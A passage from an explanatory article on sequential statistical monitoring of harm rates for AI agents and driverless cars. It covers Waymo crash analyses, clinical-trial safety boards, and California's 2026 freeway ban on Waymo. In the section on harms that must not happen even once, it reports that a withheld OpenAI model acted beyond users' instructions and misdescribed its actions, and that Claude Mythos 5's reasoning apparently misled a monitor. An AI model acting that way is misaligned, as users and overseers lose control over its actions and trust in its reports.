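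Another complaint is that Waymos often drive empty, so some of their crashes have no passengers to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample were empty. But The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also about 82%.

Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* notes that Waymo employees also wrote much of the research. Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers could use the raw data. Teoh and colleagues have since published an independent analysis, although their mileage figures still come from Waymo. Other driverless companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) can include those companies because it compares only the mix of crash types, but it can't estimate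 crash rates.

Crash totals are also a poor measure of the software's own mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main or possibly the main cause of only ten of the 64 crashes. If those crashes had doubled, the total would have risen by just 16%, far less than a test for a doubling of the total can reliably detect. A company looking for software faults could test those crashes separately, but comparing them with human crashes would require judging fault the same way in both groups.

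Fatal crashes are still too rare for either test to come close to a decision. The Argument counted two involving a Waymo in the company's first 127 million miles, neither clearly caused by the Waymo, and estimated that human drivers are involved in one every 56 million miles. At the human rate, 2.3 would be expected over the same distance, so the log-likelihood ratios are −0.9 for a doubled rate and −0.3 for a halved one.

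## How much harm happens before an alarm, and what should an alarm trigger?

A sequential test uses harm events as its evidence, so some people have to suffer harm before it can signal. Suppose the true rate is $r$ times the acceptable one and a company has designed an alarm-only test for exactly that excess. Each harm event adds $\ln r$ to the log ratio, and the exposure between events subtracts $(r-1)/r$ on average. With a 5% false-alarm limit the alarm comes at $\ln 20$, so Wald's identity gives the average number of harm events before an alarm as

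$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln r-(r-1)/r}$$

| True rate, as a multiple of the acceptable rate | Harm events before the alarm | Exposure if 1 per 10,000 user-days is acceptable | Exposure if 1 per million is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 78,000 user-days | 7.8 million user-days |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7,400 | 740,000 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2,100 | 210,000 |

These averages ignore overshoot, which raises the event counts to about 17, 4.5 and 2.8. The number of people harmed depends on the size of the excess, not on how rare the harm is, because a rarer harm takes longer to reach the same count. About half of the 15.5 events would have happened even at the acceptable rate, but nearly all the events in the last row are due to the excess.

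The table assumes that the company guessed the excess correctly. In a test for a doubling, no alarm can come before the fifth event, even if the true rate is ten times too high.

### When use doubles every month

Reporting delays, which vaccine researchers handle by adjusting the expected count, allow more harm before an alarm when a rollout is fast. Suppose the fictional money-transfer agent has 1 million user-days in its first month, and use doubles every month after that. At twice the acceptable rate of 1 per million, it reaches 15.5 harm events a few days into the fourth month. If every report takes a month to arrive, the company sees those 15.5 events a month later, when about 33 have happened. With a two-month delay, roughly four times 15.5 would have happened.

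With steady use of 1 million user-days a month, the same one-month delay would add only two harm events. Time spent deciding how to respond to an alarm adds harm just as late reports do. While use is doubling monthly, each week of discussion adds about 17% to the number harmed.

### What a record with no harm shows

If the harm rate is $\lambda$, the probability of no harm events in exposure $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is 3.0, so a record with no events puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at

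$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

(The limit of 3.7 for Austin's crashes was higher because it came from a two-sided interval, with only 2.5% on each side.) One million user-days without a misdirected payment therefore rule out rates above 3 per million, which is three times what the company accepts. To rule out rates above the accepted 1 per million, the company would need 3 million user-days without one. The formula is valid for only one planned check.

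A system's true rate also has to be far below the limit for the system to have a good chance of passing. For a 90% chance of getting through 3 million user-days without an event, the rate would have to be about 0.035 events per million user-days, 28 times lower than the rate the company is trying to rule out.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates such software needs. For a typical aviation target of one failure per billion hours, the formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving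 cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

Popular AI systems accumulate exposure far faster than a test fleet. A service with 100 million daily users collects 3 billion user-days in a month. But at that scale, a catastrophe rate of one per billion user-days would mean one catastrophe every ten days, so the company needs a far lower rate, which takes far more exposure to demonstrate. However many people use a system, a year without a catastrophe only excludes an average of more than three a year at that level of use. If use grows tenfold the next year, the same record only excludes an average of more than 30 a year.

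### Harms that must not happen even once

The alarm-only test can trigger after one event only if the company designed it for at least a twentyfold excess, and by then the harm has happened. If even one occurrence of a harm is unacceptable, the company needs a protection other than counting, such as limiting what the agent can do, making its actions reversible, requiring a person's approval, or not releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then describe inaccurately what it had done, which the tests found without any user having to be harmed.

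Combining safeguards helps less than their separate failure rates suggest. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. It also applies to AI monitors, since Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning apparently led the monitor to misjudge the model's actions.

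*Near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't, can give earlier warning. Suppose the money-transfer agent tries to pay the wrong person once per 1,000 user-days, and the bank's name check stops all but one in 1,000 of these attempts. A test on attempts would detect a doubling in their rate after about 15.5 attempts, when the expected number of completed wrong payments is 0.016.

This works only if attempts lead to harm at a stable rate. If the bank's check breaks down, harm could rise a thousandfold with no change in the number of attempts. The harms also have to come by the same route as the near misses. A fraudster whose account name matches the payee's would pass the check and never appear among the blocked attempts. The company has to log attempts the same way throughout, and a repair has to prevent the dangerous attempts as well as the easily blocked ones. The one-in-1,000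 figure is also hard to confirm. The zero-event limit applies here too, so the company would need 3,000 attempts with none getting through to show that the share is below that.

### What trial boards do when results cross a boundary

In clinical trials, an alarm usually goes to a *data and safety monitoring board*. This is a group of outside experts, normally including doctors and a statistician, who see the accumulating results while the trial's sponsor does not. Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, show how such a board can use an SPRT to monitor a particular side effect. They recommend that sponsors set the criteria at the outset, even for a trial without a comparison group.

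A trial's data monitoring board advises the sponsor, who decides what to do. Under the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a nonbinding draft guidance, the board can recommend ending the trial, excluding patients at high risk, changing the dose, or telling participants about the new risk. It can also recommend suspending enrolment or treatment until a specific uncertainty is resolved. After a review, the board usually recommends continuing the trial unchanged.

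The FDA considers it appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, but it warns that repeated checks can also produce false findings of harm. It wants boards to weigh a treatment's benefits before they recommend stopping. A crossed boundary is therefore strong grounds for action, but the board still has to decide what to do.

That judgement depends partly on whether the excess is real. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues point out in *Decisions About Early Termination* that staff may have more contact with one group of participants than another, so a higher rate of recorded harms may reflect better reporting. The FDA also distinguishes between side effects that can be linked to a drug on the basis of a single case and those, such as heart attacks in older people, that can be linked to it only by comparing rates. Similarly, investigators may be able to confirm from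 an AI agent's log that it deleted a file, but they can't establish from any log that a chatbot caused someone's depression.

### Ruling out harm to survival

Cancer trials often have too few deaths to measure a drug's effect on survival. The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), another draft, asks sponsors to choose a threshold for possible harm before the trial and to collect enough data to rule it out. It also asks them to schedule checks by the number of deaths instead of by date, and to state whether they must act if the results cross a boundary.

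*6 choose 4* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to set the thresholds, using POLARIX, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. It uses the *hazard ratio*, the death rate with the new treatment divided by the rate with the old one, and treats 1.3 as harmful and 0.8 as a plausible benefit. Fleming and colleagues proposed a guideline in 2024 that sets the threshold at each early check so that a treatment with a true ratio of 0.8 has a 90% chance of passing. One alternative requires an ordinary 95% confidence interval to exclude 1.3 at every check.

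| Deaths so far | Fleming: pass if the ratio is below | Chance that a harmful treatment passes | 95% interval: pass if the ratio is below | Chance that a beneficial treatment passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1.050 | 15.7% | 0.858 | 62.9% |
| 110 | 1.021 | 10.3% | 0.895 | 72.1% |
| 131 | 1.001 | 6.7% | 0.923 | 79.3% |
| 178 | 0.969 | 2.5% | 0.969 | 90.0% |

Requiring firm proof of safety from early data can stop a treatment that seems to be helping. A beneficial treatment passes all four checks 82% of the time under Fleming's guideline and 58% under the interval rule. At the trial's first survival analysis, the estimated ratio was 0.94, which would have passed any of Fleming's three early thresholds and failed all three of the interval rule's. An FDA advisory committee later voted in favour of the new combination.

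These rules reverse the burden of proof in an alarm-only SPRT, under which the rollout continues unless the evidence shows excess harm. A company could use the SPRT to raise alarms and an upper limit to decide when to expand. For the money-transfer agent, ruling out a doubled rate at a single planned check would take 1.5 million user-days without a harm event, or 2.4 million with one. Until then, the absence of an alarm would not justify adding users.

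### Comparing the responses

Suppose the money-transfer agent has 100,000 daily users when the alarm comes, its harm rate is twice the acceptable rate, and use would keep doubling every month if nobody intervened. The figures assume that the older version has the acceptable rate and that asking users to approve each payment catches 80% of errors. In every row except the first, the company also stops adding users.

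| Response | Wrong payments in the next 30 days | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate while the rollout continues | 8.7 | Staff time |
| Pause expansion | 6 | New customers wait |
| Roll back to the older version | 3 | Users lose improvements, perhaps including security fixes |
| Require approval of each payment | 1.2 | Every payment takes longer |
| Switch off payments | 0 | Users lose the main service |

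Pausing expansion causes little disruption, but it leaves every existing user exposed. It prevents less than a third of the first month's harms, though by the second month continuing the rollout would be causing about 17 harms. A rollback helps only if the fault is new to the current version. If attackers have found a method that works on both versions, rolling back won't stop them and may reintroduce old vulnerabilities.

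The right response also depends on how likely an alarm is to be false, which differs from the false-alarm probability. This test has a 4% chance of ever raising an alarm about a version at the acceptable rate. If one version in ten has a doubled rate and the rest are at the acceptable rate, about 26% of alarms will be false. If only one version in 100 has a doubled rate, about 80% will be. A company that rarely releases a bad version should therefore begin with a response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

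A company could tie different responses to different values of the likelihood ratio. For example, it might pause expansion at 5, require approval of payments at 20 and switch payments off at 100. By Ville's inequality, the probabilities of ever taking these steps when the harm rate hasn't risen are at most 20%, 5% and 1%. If the rate has doubled, the steps come after about 8, 16 and 24 harm events on average, assuming the earlier steps haven't reduced the harm. This scheme is an illustration, and no company has published results from one like it.

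### Should the response be automatic?

Speed is the main argument for an automatic response, especially during rapid growth. An automatic rule also stops managers from explaining away an alarm that would cost them money. If managers act on 70% of correct alarms, a test with 90% power protects users in only 63% of the cases it is meant to detect.

The argument for human judgement is that the test doesn't check whether its inputs are sound. A new detector, a burst of publicity or one duplicated report could each push the ratio over the boundary. Automatic responses can also do damage, as Han and Qu found when repeated alarms made their forecasts worse. A pause in expansion is therefore the response best suited to automation, because it does little damage if the alarm is wrong. A person needs to check the data before a rollback or shutdown, preferably with a deadline after which the stricter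 action takes effect if nobody has decided.

Someone also has to be responsible for that decision. A developer knows its system best and can see the logs first, but it loses revenue when it pauses the system. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models product approval with separate gains for the developer and society. The FDA wants board members to have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, other than their fee for serving. It acknowledges that defining independence too strictly can exclude the people who know most. That problem would be worse in AI, where many of the experts work for the leading companies or own shares in them.

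A trial board can keep the sponsor from seeing the comparative results until the end, but an AI company needs details of each harm event to repair the fault. A board overseeing an AI system would therefore have to protect its independence in other ways, such as receiving the harm and exposure data directly and publishing its recommendations. For early trials without a board, Yao and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement where the sponsor appoints an internal review team that has no part in running the trial. A small AI developer could set this up more easily, although the reviewers would still work for the company.

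### The suspension of Waymo's freeway service

Regulators don't always wait for injuries. Waymo's driverless taxis entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in April and May 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It gradually resumed the rides from late July.

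The problem recurred, and a federal recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes an incident with three cars near Burlingame but dates it to 5 November, so either the accounts conflict or these were separate events.

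On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept serving city streets. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

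A test on serious crashes would not have raised this alarm, because Waymo's overall record was far better than the human benchmark. The department acted on near misses and a failed repair. Nobody knows how well these near misses predict injuries. Even if none of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November hurt anyone, the probability of injury per incident could still be as high as about 24%. A much lower probability would justify restricting freeway use while leaving the rest of the service running, because there are road workers behind the cones.

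California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, considered how long repaired software should run without failing before people trust it again. They showed that repeating the original test as if the software were new isn't always cautious enough. Doing so leaves out the software's earlier good behaviour, which is cautious, but it also leaves out the failure.

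The zero-event limit gives a rough idea of how long a new test might take. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. At the same level of freeway use, two weeks without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold fall would take about 140 days without one. Waymo can't collect that evidence from driverless rides while they are suspended. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but they may take over before a car enters a closed lane, so Waymo would also have to count the times they intervened.
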